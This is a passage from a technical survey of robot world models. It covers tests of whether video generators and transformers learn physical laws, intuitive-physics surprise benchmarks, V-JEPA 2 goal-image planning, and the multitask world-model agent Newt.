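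Fei and colleagues also checked whether VLAs use their instructions. On one group of tasks, the VLA OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models usually picked up the original object. They then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied recordings of LIBERO tasks, which raised its success under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8% without using prediction. However, the training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees. Training on one change at a time may not prepare a policy for several at once. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *VLA-GAUGE* that such training improved $\pi_{0.5}$ by 10.9 points under a combination of changes, while data aimed at that combination improved it by 31.8 points.

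DILL's 69.1% is its average over four of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus: camera, lighting, background and noise. Its training used no LIBERO-Plus images, but its encoders trained on images altered in the same four ways, so the test favours it. The same VLA trained by imitation on DILL's altered data averaged 38.2%, so the altered images alone don't account for the gain. The best competing policy without a wrist camera, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, reached 57.7%.

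Over all seven kinds of change, however, OpenVLA-OFT scored higher than DILL, 55.8% to 50.8%. DILL scored only 21.4% when the robot started in a different pose and 2.9% when the instruction was reworded. Since DILL follows its instructions when the views are swapped, it may have learned the exact wording of each instruction as a label for a task. OpenVLA-OFT scored 70.5% on reworded instructions, but this doesn't show that it understands them, because rewording doesn't affect a policy that ignores its instructions.

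## Tests of whether predictive models learn physical laws

A network may predict the next frame of a video accurately because it has learned how objects move or because the scene resembles one in its training data. Tests on familiar scenes can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers use scenes where applying a physical law and copying a similar example would give different predictions, such as a ball moving faster than any in the training data.

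### Balls, collisions and swinging lamps

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, simulated three simple kinds of motion: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls bouncing off each other, and a ball falling while it moves sideways. They trained video generators from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos of each. Each generator received the first three frames of a video, enough to work out a ball's speed, and produced the rest. Software then measured the speeds in the generated frames and compared them with the simulator's.

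Within the training range of speeds and sizes, the predictions were almost perfect. For constant motion, a generator with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speed in the true video. Outside the training range, its error was 0.427. The balls in related experiments moved at speeds between 1 and 4. A system that had learned that an undisturbed ball keeps its speed should have made accurate predictions outside the range too, since the first three frames show the speed. More data didn't reliably help. As the data grew a hundredfold, a smaller generator's error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

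Kang and colleagues then removed the middle of the speed range from the training data. When they showed the generator a medium-speed ball, the ball sped up or slowed down until it moved like the fast or slow balls from training. When the gap was narrower, the generator mostly reproduced the missing speeds correctly. In collisions, errors also stayed small for speeds surrounded by training examples and grew large for speeds beyond them.

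"How Far Is Video Generation from World Model: A Physical Law Perspective" describes its video generator's behaviour as "case-based", meaning that the generator imitates a similar training example instead of applying a rule. In one test, the generator was trained only on videos of fast balls and mirror images of those videos, so the balls moved in both directions. When it was then given a slow ball, the ball sometimes turned round partway through the generated video without hitting anything, which violates the laws of motion.

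Swapping the pairs of features seen in training showed which features a video generator relies on to match new inputs to training examples. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator that received frames of a blue ball turned it into a blue square in all 1,400 tests of this kind. Comparisons of the other pairs showed that colour took priority, followed by size, velocity and shape. One possible reason is that a change of colour alters every pixel of an object, while a change from ball to square alters only its edges. If robot video models match examples in the same way, a model might predict that a blue sponge will move like a blue block.

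The models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and sticks, which fell and collided. That allows 70 combinations, of which the researchers kept 10 for testing. People judged 67% of the generated test videos physically implausible when training covered 6 combinations, 18% when it covered 30, and 10% when it covered 60. The number of training videos also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so this test alone can't show how much of the improvement came from variety. But in the experiments with single balls, adding videos without widening the range of speeds helped little, which suggests that variety accounted for most of the improvement.

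Kang and colleagues concluded that scale alone is not enough for video generators to discover physical laws. Two years later, the evidence is more mixed. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six video generators that other groups had trained on general video and trained them further on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The generators received a picture of the lamp and a record of the ceiling's motion, so they had to learn a form of forward dynamics, with the shaking in place of a robot's action. The training loss contained no physical equation.

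The lamp's angle $\theta$ obeys

$$\ddot\theta + 2\zeta\omega\dot\theta + \omega^2\sin\theta = -\frac{\ddot u}{L}\cos\theta, \qquad \omega^2 = \frac{g}{L},$$

where $u$ is the position of the ceiling, $L$ is the effective length of the pendulum, $g$ is gravity and $\zeta$ is a small amount of damping. For small swings, $\sin\theta$ is nearly equal to $\theta$, and the period does not depend on how far the lamp swings. For larger swings, gravity pulls the lamp back less strongly than that approximation implies, so each swing takes longer:

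$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right),$$

with $\theta_0$ the largest angle in radians and $T_n$ the period of a very small swing. Between 10° and 60° the period grows by 7.1%. This effect accounts for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, so a generator that missed it would lose very little in training.

Li and colleagues tested whether six generators reproduced the way a swinging lamp's period lengthens as its swings get wider. They gave each generator two seconds of earlier motion, released the lamp and timed its swings. Five of the six showed the lengthening. The generators might have just continued the rhythm of those two seconds, so the researchers replaced that motion with an artificial swing whose period did not depend on its size. Most of the lengthening remained.

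Some generators also extrapolated. The training pendulums were 0.81 to 1.51 metres long, and the test pendulums were 0.70 and 1.76 metres long. Three generators always produced swings that implied a length outside the training range, shorter for the 0.70-metre pendulum and longer for the 1.76-metre one. A fourth did so in at least 33 of 36 cases. Under case-based imitation, the swings should have matched the nearest training length instead.

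Pretraining on general video most likely explains the difference from the earlier result. Li and colleagues also trained two networks on the lamp videos without a pretrained generator. These networks fitted the videos more closely than Wan, the most accurate of the six generators, but extrapolated in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases. In scenes with three hanging objects, they merged the objects into one. However, general video probably contains swinging objects of many lengths, so a length outside the lamp data may not have been new to the pretrained generators.

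The successes also depended on giving the models the earlier motion. Given only a single picture of a lamp at 60°, the generator HunyuanVideo left the lamp motionless in mid-air, and only Wan reproduced the longer period. A version of Wan also learned to simulate a block that rocks on a shaking floor, but when the block struck the floor, it lost only 31% as much rotational speed as it should have. Li and colleagues suggest that impacts are harder to learn because they are brief, whereas gravity acts throughout every swing. This is a worrying weakness for robots, because grasping, pressing and inserting all depend on contact.

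### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test by examining whether a network that predicts a system well can use what it has learned to answer a different question about the same system. They give the example of Kepler, who could predict the planets' positions accurately by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton's law of gravity explained those ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry didn't cover.

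Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the network learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

Newtonian mechanics summarises such a system by its state: the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of the bodies. If the network works from this state, it should learn new quantities that depend on the state from very few examples. The test has four steps:

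1. The researchers choose a simple quantity that depends only on the state, namely a weighted sum of its components.
2. They label 100 points on different orbits with this quantity and train a copy of the network further on them.
3. They record the copy's predictions for other orbits.
4. They repeat this with 100 datasets and measure how similar the predictions for any two orbits tend to be.

For two orbit sequences $x_i$ and $x_j$, the measure is

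$$\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\left(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\hat m_D$ is the copy trained on dataset $D$ and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over datasets. The score is close to zero if the copies consistently give the two sequences similar answers. Vafa and colleagues compared these scores with those of a simple model that received the true state as its input. For example, weekly and six-monthly records of a planet look different but can end in the same state, and a network that works from the state would treat them alike. The transformer didn't match the comparison model. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

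They then tested gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from many more solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, and some of them didn't include distance at all. These formulas are probably not laws inside the network, since such a search will return something odd when no simple formula fits. But the same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true state.

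A planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, so the force on it can't be calculated from the orbit alone, even with Newton's laws. This weakens the main test but doesn't explain the failure. Vafa and colleagues found nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be calculated from their motion. In the force experiments that produced the formulas, they also supplied two labelled points from each test orbit, which are enough to determine the unknown masses if the network applies the right law.

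*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into 7,000 bins along each axis and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to compute. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs to stop small errors from building up.

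They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With only the last two, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough in principle, because together they give position and velocity, which is all that Newton's equation needs. With 100 positions, the network encoded the force less precisely but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. Its method was now closer to Kepler's, which describes the shape of the orbit, than to Newton's, which calculates the force. Its predictions were also more accurate, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

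Prediction error can be a poor guide to whether a network has learned a law, because the network with the lowest error had learned ellipses instead. Liu and colleagues measured what information the network contained, but not whether it could use that information for a new task, so they didn't fully answer the challenge from Vafa and colleagues.

The difference matters when something disturbs the system. An ellipse describes the orbit of an undisturbed planet, but it would not predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine, and robots constantly disturb their surroundings. The swinging-lamp tests are more encouraging here. Li and colleagues halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through a video, and the lamp in Wan's videos responded accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

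### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists study what infants expect of objects by showing them impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears, and measuring whether they look for longer. Researchers have adapted this method for video models. They show a model two nearly identical videos, one possible and one impossible, and compare its prediction errors, which they call "surprise":

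$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}.$$

A positive score counts as correct, so guessing gives 50%.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that is trained to fill in hidden parts of a video. It predicts a compact numerical description of those parts instead of their pixels. The researchers showed it some frames and measured surprise as the distance between its predicted description of the next frames and the description of the frames that actually followed. The network had not been trained on the test videos or to tell possible events from impossible ones.

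V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of video pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels and two models that answer in text, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than networks with random weights. These results support the idea that predicting compact descriptions helps, though the models also differed in their training data, and the text models had to compare the videos in words. Garrido and colleagues chose the length of past video that gave each model its best score on each property, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

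The results for individual physical properties matter more for robots. A smaller V-JEPA clearly beat untrained networks at detecting objects that vanished or jumped from place to place. It showed no significant gain on GRASP for collisions, or on either GRASP or InfLevel for solidity, the principle that one solid object cannot pass through another. These are among the principles a robot needs to push a drawer or fit a lid. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the network saw too few frames per second to follow precise contact.

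*IntPhys 2* (2025) introduced a harder benchmark with more complex and varied simulated scenes. It tests whether models understand that objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and are solid. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), current models often performed at chance on it, while people scored close to the maximum. The high score on the original IntPhys therefore doesn't carry over to more complicated scenes, even when the principles are much the same.

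A model can also get a correct score for the wrong reason. The usual measure averages the error over the whole picture, so a difference in the background could decide the result. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each impossible event became visible and measured the error only at those places and times. They compared four V-JEPA models, including one from the newer V-JEPA 2 family, on the original IntPhys and another simple benchmark, Physical Concepts.

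One model, trained on video from cameras worn by young children, fell from about 80% to 54% accuracy on tests of continuous movement when scored with the local measure, so much of its apparent success had come from parts of the video other than the impossible event. A larger model's accuracy rose from about 68% to 73%, which shows that the usual measure can also miss correct responses. All four models scored below 50% on tests of whether moving objects keep their direction, whichever measure the researchers used.

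Xu and Cai also report that the two measures disagreed on 28.7% of the pairs in Physical Concepts. That figure comes from early in one small model's training, when the model was right on only 44% of pairs by the usual measure and 47% by the local one. Two measures of a model that is close to guessing will often disagree. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs.

A perfect score on these tests would not show that a model can control a robot, because noticing that a cup has vanished is easier than predicting how far it will slide after a push. Using a model to choose actions tests this more directly, and researchers have since used V-JEPA 2 to plan a robot's movements.

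### Learning from block towers

Children learn about objects partly by handling them, so perhaps a network needs to act as well as watch. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text and answers in text, using simulated towers of two to four blocks. In one task, the model judged whether a tower was stable. In others, it gave the distance to move a misplaced block, which lay either on top of the tower or on the floor beside it.

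The researchers trained separate copies, each on one task with 10,000 images. Some learned by trial and error, proposing 16 answers for each image and receiving a higher reward for moving the block closer to the best position, with a large bonus if the tower stood. Others learned to reproduce the best answer, much as in imitation learning. The table gives average rewards; the maximum possible is 20.

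| Trained to | Tested on | Trial and error | Copying answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre the top block | The same task | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Judge stability | Centring the top block | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Centre the top block | Centring the floor block | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Centre the floor block | Centring the top block | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Move the floor block sideways and up | Centring the floor block | 5.4 | 19.3 |

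Both methods worked almost perfectly on the practised task, but neither transferred reliably, even between the top-block and floor-block tasks. Those two tasks both require the sideways distance to the centre, and differ only in the size of that distance and the height of the block. On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, the copies that had practised judging stability were right about 60% of the time, below the human average.

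Some failures were errors of format. In the last row of the table, the copy trained by trial and error often gave two numbers when the task required one. Counting only valid answers raises its score from 5.4 to 12.8. The models also contained relevant information that they didn't use. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could read a tower's stability from the network's internal activity even before the extra training, though a few pixels along the middle of the image may be enough to determine it. An older model that had practised centring the top block also learned to judge stability faster than an unpractised one, so practice can help a model learn a new task even when it fails that task at first.

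This is evidence against the idea that trial and error automatically teaches general physics, but it is weaker evidence about world models. The training rewarded right answers and never required the model to predict what the tower would do next. In the main experiment, the model didn't see the result of its move. A version that was shown two earlier moves and their results transferred no better, but it was also trained only to choose a good final move.

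### Does a robot need explicit physical variables?

One response to these failures is to represent physical quantities explicitly in the model. The position paper *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot's world model has to preserve contact, material properties and forces, as well as the shapes and positions of objects. Ordinary video rarely records the first three.

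Two boxes on a table look identical, but one weighs 0.5 kilograms and the other 2 kilograms. If the coefficient of friction is $\mu = 0.4$, a box of mass $m$ starts to slide only when a robot pushes it with a force greater than $\mu mg$, which is about 2 newtons for the light box and 8 for the heavy one. A push of 5 newtons therefore moves only the light box, and no model can predict from a single photograph whether the pushed box will slide. A model with explicit variables for mass and friction could estimate them from a gentle test push, then use the same equation for a harder push.

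Karcini and colleagues describe several ways to build in such structure. Deep Lagrangian Networks, for example, start from the equations of mechanics and learn the terms for inertia and gravity from data. Other models represent a scene as points or particles in three dimensions and predict how they move. A network can also learn extra internal variables without a designer specifying each one. In *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), a learned component of this kind raised the rating of Cosmos 3 Nano, a video generator, for obeying physics from 4.50 to 4.82 out of 5. An older, smaller generator gained only 0.11, and these ratings measure the quality of videos, not robot performance.

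The swinging lamps show that a network can sometimes infer the relevant quantity itself. Li and colleagues gave their generators the pendulum's length as a number, but the generators inferred the period mainly from the picture. When they supplied a wrong length, Wan's average error was under 4 centimetres, while the exact equation with the same wrong length was off by at least 17 centimetres. An explicit variable helps only if its value is right, and a robot also has to estimate friction and mass from its sensors. The missed impacts, however, support Karcini and colleagues' concern about contact.

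Robots may also not need universal laws. To wipe a table, a robot needs to predict what the sponge will do over the next second or so, at the speeds and pressures it will use. Kang and colleagues' generators were accurate between their training examples, and the orbit network that fitted ellipses predicted better than the one that encoded forces. A robot can also limit its errors by looking again and correcting itself. When Li and colleagues replaced the generators' own earlier frames with true ones every two seconds, 61% to 76% of the remaining error in the lamp's sideways position disappeared.

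This reply is convincing for familiar tasks, but local accuracy helps with a new kind of task only if the new motion falls within the range of what the model has learned. Ironing might fall within that range for a robot with plenty of data on pressing, dragging and handling cloth, while tying a tight knot might fall outside it if the robot has only handled loose cord. The robot also can't correct some mistakes after making them, such as crushing an egg.

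Planning makes the problem worse, because a robot that searches for the action with the best predicted result may choose one whose prediction is wrong. Karcini and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which a false prediction leads to a bad action, which takes the robot into a situation even less like its training data. They therefore want world models to estimate how reliable each prediction is, so that a robot has some warning when it reaches the limit of what its model can predict.

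## Planning with learned dynamics: V-JEPA 2 and multi-task reinforcement learning

A robot with a forward dynamics model can predict what each candidate action would do to the scene, then pick the action with the best predicted result. A world action model such as DreamZero instead produces the action together with the video. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains that planning with a forward dynamics model might help with new tasks because what the model has learned about the environment is separate from the goal, so engineers can change the goal and keep the model. Imitation learning doesn't separate the two, because it trains a policy on which action to take and not on what the other actions would have done.

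The planner still needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. V-JEPA 2, a system from Meta, uses a picture of the desired result. Other systems use a reward, a number that measures how well the robot is doing.

### How V-JEPA 2 learns and plans

V-JEPA 2 is the successor to V-JEPA, the network that did well on some of the tests of surprise at impossible events. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, without any record of actions. Like V-JEPA, it learned to fill in hidden patches of each clip without drawing their pixels. An encoder $E$ turns each patch into features, a list of numbers that describes it, and a predictor $P$ estimates the features of the hidden patches from the visible ones. These features can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass in a field, and keep the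 path of a ball rolling across it. If $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $y$ is the full clip and $\Delta$ marks where the gaps are, training minimises

$$\left\| P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\|_1$$

over the hidden patches, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. The network could cheat by giving every patch the same features, which would make the error zero. To prevent this, the targets come from $\bar{E}$, a slowly updated copy of the encoder that training doesn't adjust directly.

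At this point the network can estimate how a video is likely to continue, but not what a particular motor command would change. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on just under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a dataset in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. Each four-second clip has 16 frames, and each frame comes with the gripper's position, orientation and opening. An action is the change in these values from one frame to the next. The predictor learned to estimate the features of the next frame from the frames, gripper readings and actions so far. The researchers also trained it to predict two steps ahead, using its own first prediction to make the second, because longer plans require this.

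The recordings had no task names, rewards or success labels, and they included failed attempts. An advantage of learning dynamics is that a model can learn from failures that would be bad examples to copy. A failed grasp still accurately records what happens when a gripper closes next to a cup.

To use the model, someone supplies a photograph of the goal, which the encoder turns into features $z_g$. Let $z_k$ be the features of the current camera image and $s_k$ the current state of the gripper. The planner looks for the actions $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T$ that minimise

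$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T}) = \left\| P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\|_1,$$

the distance between the predicted features after $T$ actions and those of the goal picture. It searches with the cross-entropy method, which samples random actions, keeps the best few, and samples again near those.

The real features of one image are about 360,000 numbers, but the procedure is the same with two. Suppose the current image has features (2, 1) and the goal picture has (8, 4). An action is a move of the gripper to the right and forward, in centimetres. Suppose also that the model predicts that each centimetre to the right adds 1 to the first feature, and each centimetre forward adds 1 to the second. The planner samples five moves:

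| Move (right, forward) | Predicted features | Distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (7, 2) | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| (3, 4) | (5, 5) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| (−2, 3) | (0, 4) | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| (1, −4) | (3, −3) | 5 + 7 = 12 |
| (−5, −1) | (−3, 0) | 11 + 4 = 15 |

The planner keeps the best two moves, whose average is (4, 2.5). That average move would lead to (6, 3.5), which is 2.5 centimetres from the goal and closer than either of the two moves would get. The planner then samples five new moves around (4, 2.5), with a spread of 1 centimetre sideways and 1.5 forward, to match how much the best two varied. After several batches, the samples cluster around a good move. The robot makes that move, takes a new picture and plans again from there, so it can correct for small prediction errors.

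In the robot trials, the planner sampled ten batches of 800 actions and kept the best ten from each. It looked only one action ahead, so it chose whatever made the scene look more like the goal picture straight away. This is a problem for moving a cup onto a plate, because the arm has to go to the cup first, which may not make the scene look any more like the goal picture. For these tasks the researchers supplied two more pictures, one of the cup in the gripper and one of the cup near its destination. The planner worked towards the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the goal picture for 4.

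### Trials in two new laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid, without collecting any data there. They compared it with Octo, a VLA that accepts goal images. Octo had already been trained on Open X-Embodiment, and they trained it further by imitation on all of Droid. For this, they picked random moments in the recordings and used a frame from slightly later as the goal, so the recorded actions showed how to reach it. Each percentage below combines ten attempts in each laboratory.

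| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

In the tasks with objects, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 77 of 120 attempts and Octo in 25. A gap that large is probably not due to chance, but its cause is harder to tell because the two systems differ in their pretraining data and networks as well as in whether they plan. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked well, which would have favoured V-JEPA 2-AC if they judged the positions mainly by its performance.

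V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp. The starting positions and goal images probably explain this result, which is another reason not to treat these percentages as fixed properties of a skill.

The researchers also tested the same planning method with a different model, Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA trained on 20 million hours of video. They trained it further on Droid to predict the results of actions. In one of the laboratories, Cosmos succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts at grasping or placing objects, against 21 of 40 for V-JEPA 2-AC. But Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action with 80 samples per batch, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800. At 18 actions, picking up and placing an object would take 72 minutes with Cosmos and about 5 with V-JEPA 2-AC. The experiment is therefore good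 evidence that predicting features is more practical for planning, but weaker evidence that the features capture physics better, because Cosmos had a tenth as many samples to choose from.

Predicted features are hard to inspect, as *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) also notes, so Assran and colleagues trained a separate network to turn them into rough images. They then gave V-JEPA 2-AC the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed on a cup and once with it open. In the predicted images, the cup moved with the closed gripper and stayed put with the open one. This demonstration is small, but it is the right kind of test for cause and effect because only the action changed. In a longer prediction, the cup ended up slightly lower than in reality, so errors build up.

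"Zero-shot" in these trials means a new laboratory and no training for the particular task, but not a new task category. The trials covered four skills: reaching, grasping, moving while holding something, and picking and placing. All of them consist of moving a gripper and closing or opening it around a solid object. Classified by motion and contact, they make up perhaps two task categories, reaching and grasp-and-carry. Both were probably common in the 62 hours of training data, which recorded people steering the same kind of arm at a table. The trials are therefore good evidence of generalisation to new environments, but they didn't test different kinds of task, such as ironing or untying.

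### Cameras and long plans

V-JEPA 2-AC must infer from a single camera image which way "10 centimetres to the left" points. The robot's base is often out of view, and then the image doesn't determine the direction. Assran and colleagues measured the effect by moving the camera around the table, from roughly 35 to 85 degrees from the robot's base, and having the arm make 200 random moves at each position. They then compared the real moves with those the model inferred from images taken before and after each move. For moves of about 5 centimetres, the average error was 1.6 centimetres. The inferred directions were mostly the correct ones rotated by an angle that changed almost in proportion to the camera's position.

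A rotation of 20 degrees, for example, would send a 10-centimetre move about 3.4 centimetres to one side. When the arm only has to reach a position, it can correct the error over the next few steps, and in the trials it always got within 4 centimetres of the goal. Grasping the rim of a cup leaves less room for error. The researchers suggest letting the robot make some random moves in each new setting and using them to compute a corrective rotation, though they didn't do this in their trials.

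This weakness differs from the one in the two-bag experiment, where the camera angle made a policy choose the wrong object. Here the goal picture sets the task, so the camera angle can't change which task the robot attempts, but it can make the robot do that task badly. The model still depended on its viewpoint even though it predicted the results of actions, and training on Droid's left and right cameras together made performance worse unless the model also had information about the camera's position.

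Planning further ahead would reduce the need for intermediate pictures, but it is difficult because each prediction builds on the last, so errors grow, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with each step. With only ten options per step, there are 100 million possible eight-step plans.

Fast motion may be a further problem. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that when a model of this family learns to predict the features of a single frame, no encoder can make those features contain velocity, because a still image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, but it can estimate speed by comparing successive frames. Its robot also finished each move before planning the next, so the limitation probably mattered little in the trials. It would matter more for catching or throwing. A goal photograph also can't specify speed, so it can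 show where a ball should be but not how fast it should be moving.

### V-JEPA 2.1 and other successors

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the errors to the original training objective. V-JEPA 2 was scored only on hidden patches, so nothing in its training required the features of visible patches to keep precise local detail, and they could hold information about the whole scene instead. The new version is also scored on the visible patches. This made it much easier to read depth from the features, which helps when a gripper has to move towards or away from the camera.

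The V-JEPA 2.1 paper repeated the arm trials with the same task files and a cup. With one-step planning, V-JEPA 2 grasped successfully in 60% of attempts and V-JEPA 2.1 in 70%. Planning eight steps ahead raised V-JEPA 2.1 to 80%, whereas longer plans made V-JEPA 2 worse. Pick-and-place success stayed at 80%. Each figure comes from ten attempts, so the advertised 20-point improvement in grasping is the difference between 6 successes and 8, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.63. The change in how the arm failed is more informative. It now mostly went to the right place, but closed the gripper too early or loosened it on the way. Contact remained the hard part, as it was for the video generators, whose rocking blocks lost too little speed when they hit the floor.

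Mur-Labadia and colleagues also used the features for wheeled navigation, where a model has to plan a two-second path towards a goal image. Their model was about as accurate as an earlier navigation model and took 10.6 seconds per plan instead of 103. The encoder carried over to this task, but the part that predicts the results of actions had to learn from navigation data, since steering a vehicle has little in common with moving a gripper.

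Other papers address different limitations. *H-JEPA* (2026) introduces hierarchical world models for visual planning, and *JEPA Dots* (2026) works on controlling the robot with language instead of a goal picture. Others use V-JEPA features without searching over actions. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) gives a VLA the frozen V-JEPA 2 features as an additional input, and *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds a world action model on V-JEPA features. These designs run faster, but the robot no longer compares the predicted results of different actions.

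### Learning from rewards inside a model

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. On a physical robot this is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers let the system do most of its practice inside a learned model. Such a model has to predict rewards as well as states. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define it by a probability distribution, which in simpler notation is

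$$p(s', o', r \mid s, a).$$

The model estimates the probability of each next state $s'$, observation $o'$ and reward $r$, given the current internal state $s$ and an action $a$.

There are two common ways to use the model. One is to train a policy inside it. The program encodes a real observation, the policy proposes an action, and the model predicts the next state and reward. Repeating this for several steps gives an imagined rollout, and training adjusts the policy so that its rollouts yield more reward. The system also acts periodically in the real environment, and the new data improve the model. Ha and Schmidhuber popularised this approach in 2018 by training agents entirely inside simulations that a neural network generated. The Dreamer series extended it to a wide range of tasks with one algorithm, and DayDreamer applied it to physical robots.

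The other way is to search for a good action at each step, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, but with predicted reward in place of the distance to a picture. A plan of $H$ steps gets the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^H \hat q_H,$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\hat q_H$ is the "value", an estimate of all the reward that will follow once the plan has ended.

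Suppose the table-wiping robot gets a reward of 1 for each step that removes crumbs, and $\gamma = 0.9$. It could sweep at the crumbs with its bare gripper, with predicted rewards of 1, 0 and 0 over three steps and a value of 1 afterwards. This plan scores $1 + 0.729 \times 1 \approx 1.7$. Or it could fetch the sponge, with predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and a value of 5 afterwards, which scores $0.81 + 0.729 \times 5 \approx 4.5$. The robot therefore fetches the sponge, even though the first two steps earn no reward. The value lets a three-step plan take account of what happens later, which V-JEPA 2-AC could only do with extra pictures. However, the value depends on the reward, so a robot can't simply reuse it when the task changes from wiping to ironing.

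### Newt: one model for 200 tasks

In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) trained a single agent, Newt, on 200 simulated tasks. Many involve a robot arm manipulating objects, and the others include walking robots, mazes, a moon lander and 27 Atari games. Newt receives a written instruction that describes the task and the body it controls. In most experiments it also receives exact positions and speeds from the simulator instead of camera images, which removes much of the difficulty a real robot faces.

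Newt has separate parts that predict the next internal state, the reward and the value, plus a policy that suggests actions to the planner. It doesn't reconstruct images. It learned first from 10 to 40 demonstrations per task and then from 100 million steps of practice spread over all the tasks. Throughout, the policy's training included a term for copying recorded actions. Producing the demonstrations took another billion steps of practice, because they came from 200 agents that had each practised one task for 5 million steps.

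Newt's average normalised score on the training tasks was 0.438, higher than the scores of two standard reinforcement learning methods without a world model. But on the Atari games and two other groups of tasks, it often did no better than a policy trained by imitation alone. Hansen and colleagues suspect that this is because these tasks have so little in common, which fits the idea that a shared model helps only when tasks share dynamics. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a single undivided model performs poorly on very different tasks, and propose a modular one.

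To test Newt's learned dynamics, the researchers had it plan up to 48 steps ahead and carry out the whole plan without new observations, although it had trained on predictions only 3 steps long. On most of the eight tasks tested, it did nearly as well as when it could replan at every step. In the failures, a walking robot's predicted motion drifted away from its actual motion, a moon lander didn't slow down after reaching its target, and the model couldn't predict random events in an Atari game.

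The most relevant test used 20 tasks and robot bodies that Newt had never trained on. Without any practice, Newt scored 0.192 on average, against 0.013 for an untrained copy. Both then practised each task separately for 100,000 steps, with rewards but no demonstrations. Newt reached 0.868 and the copy reached 0.480.

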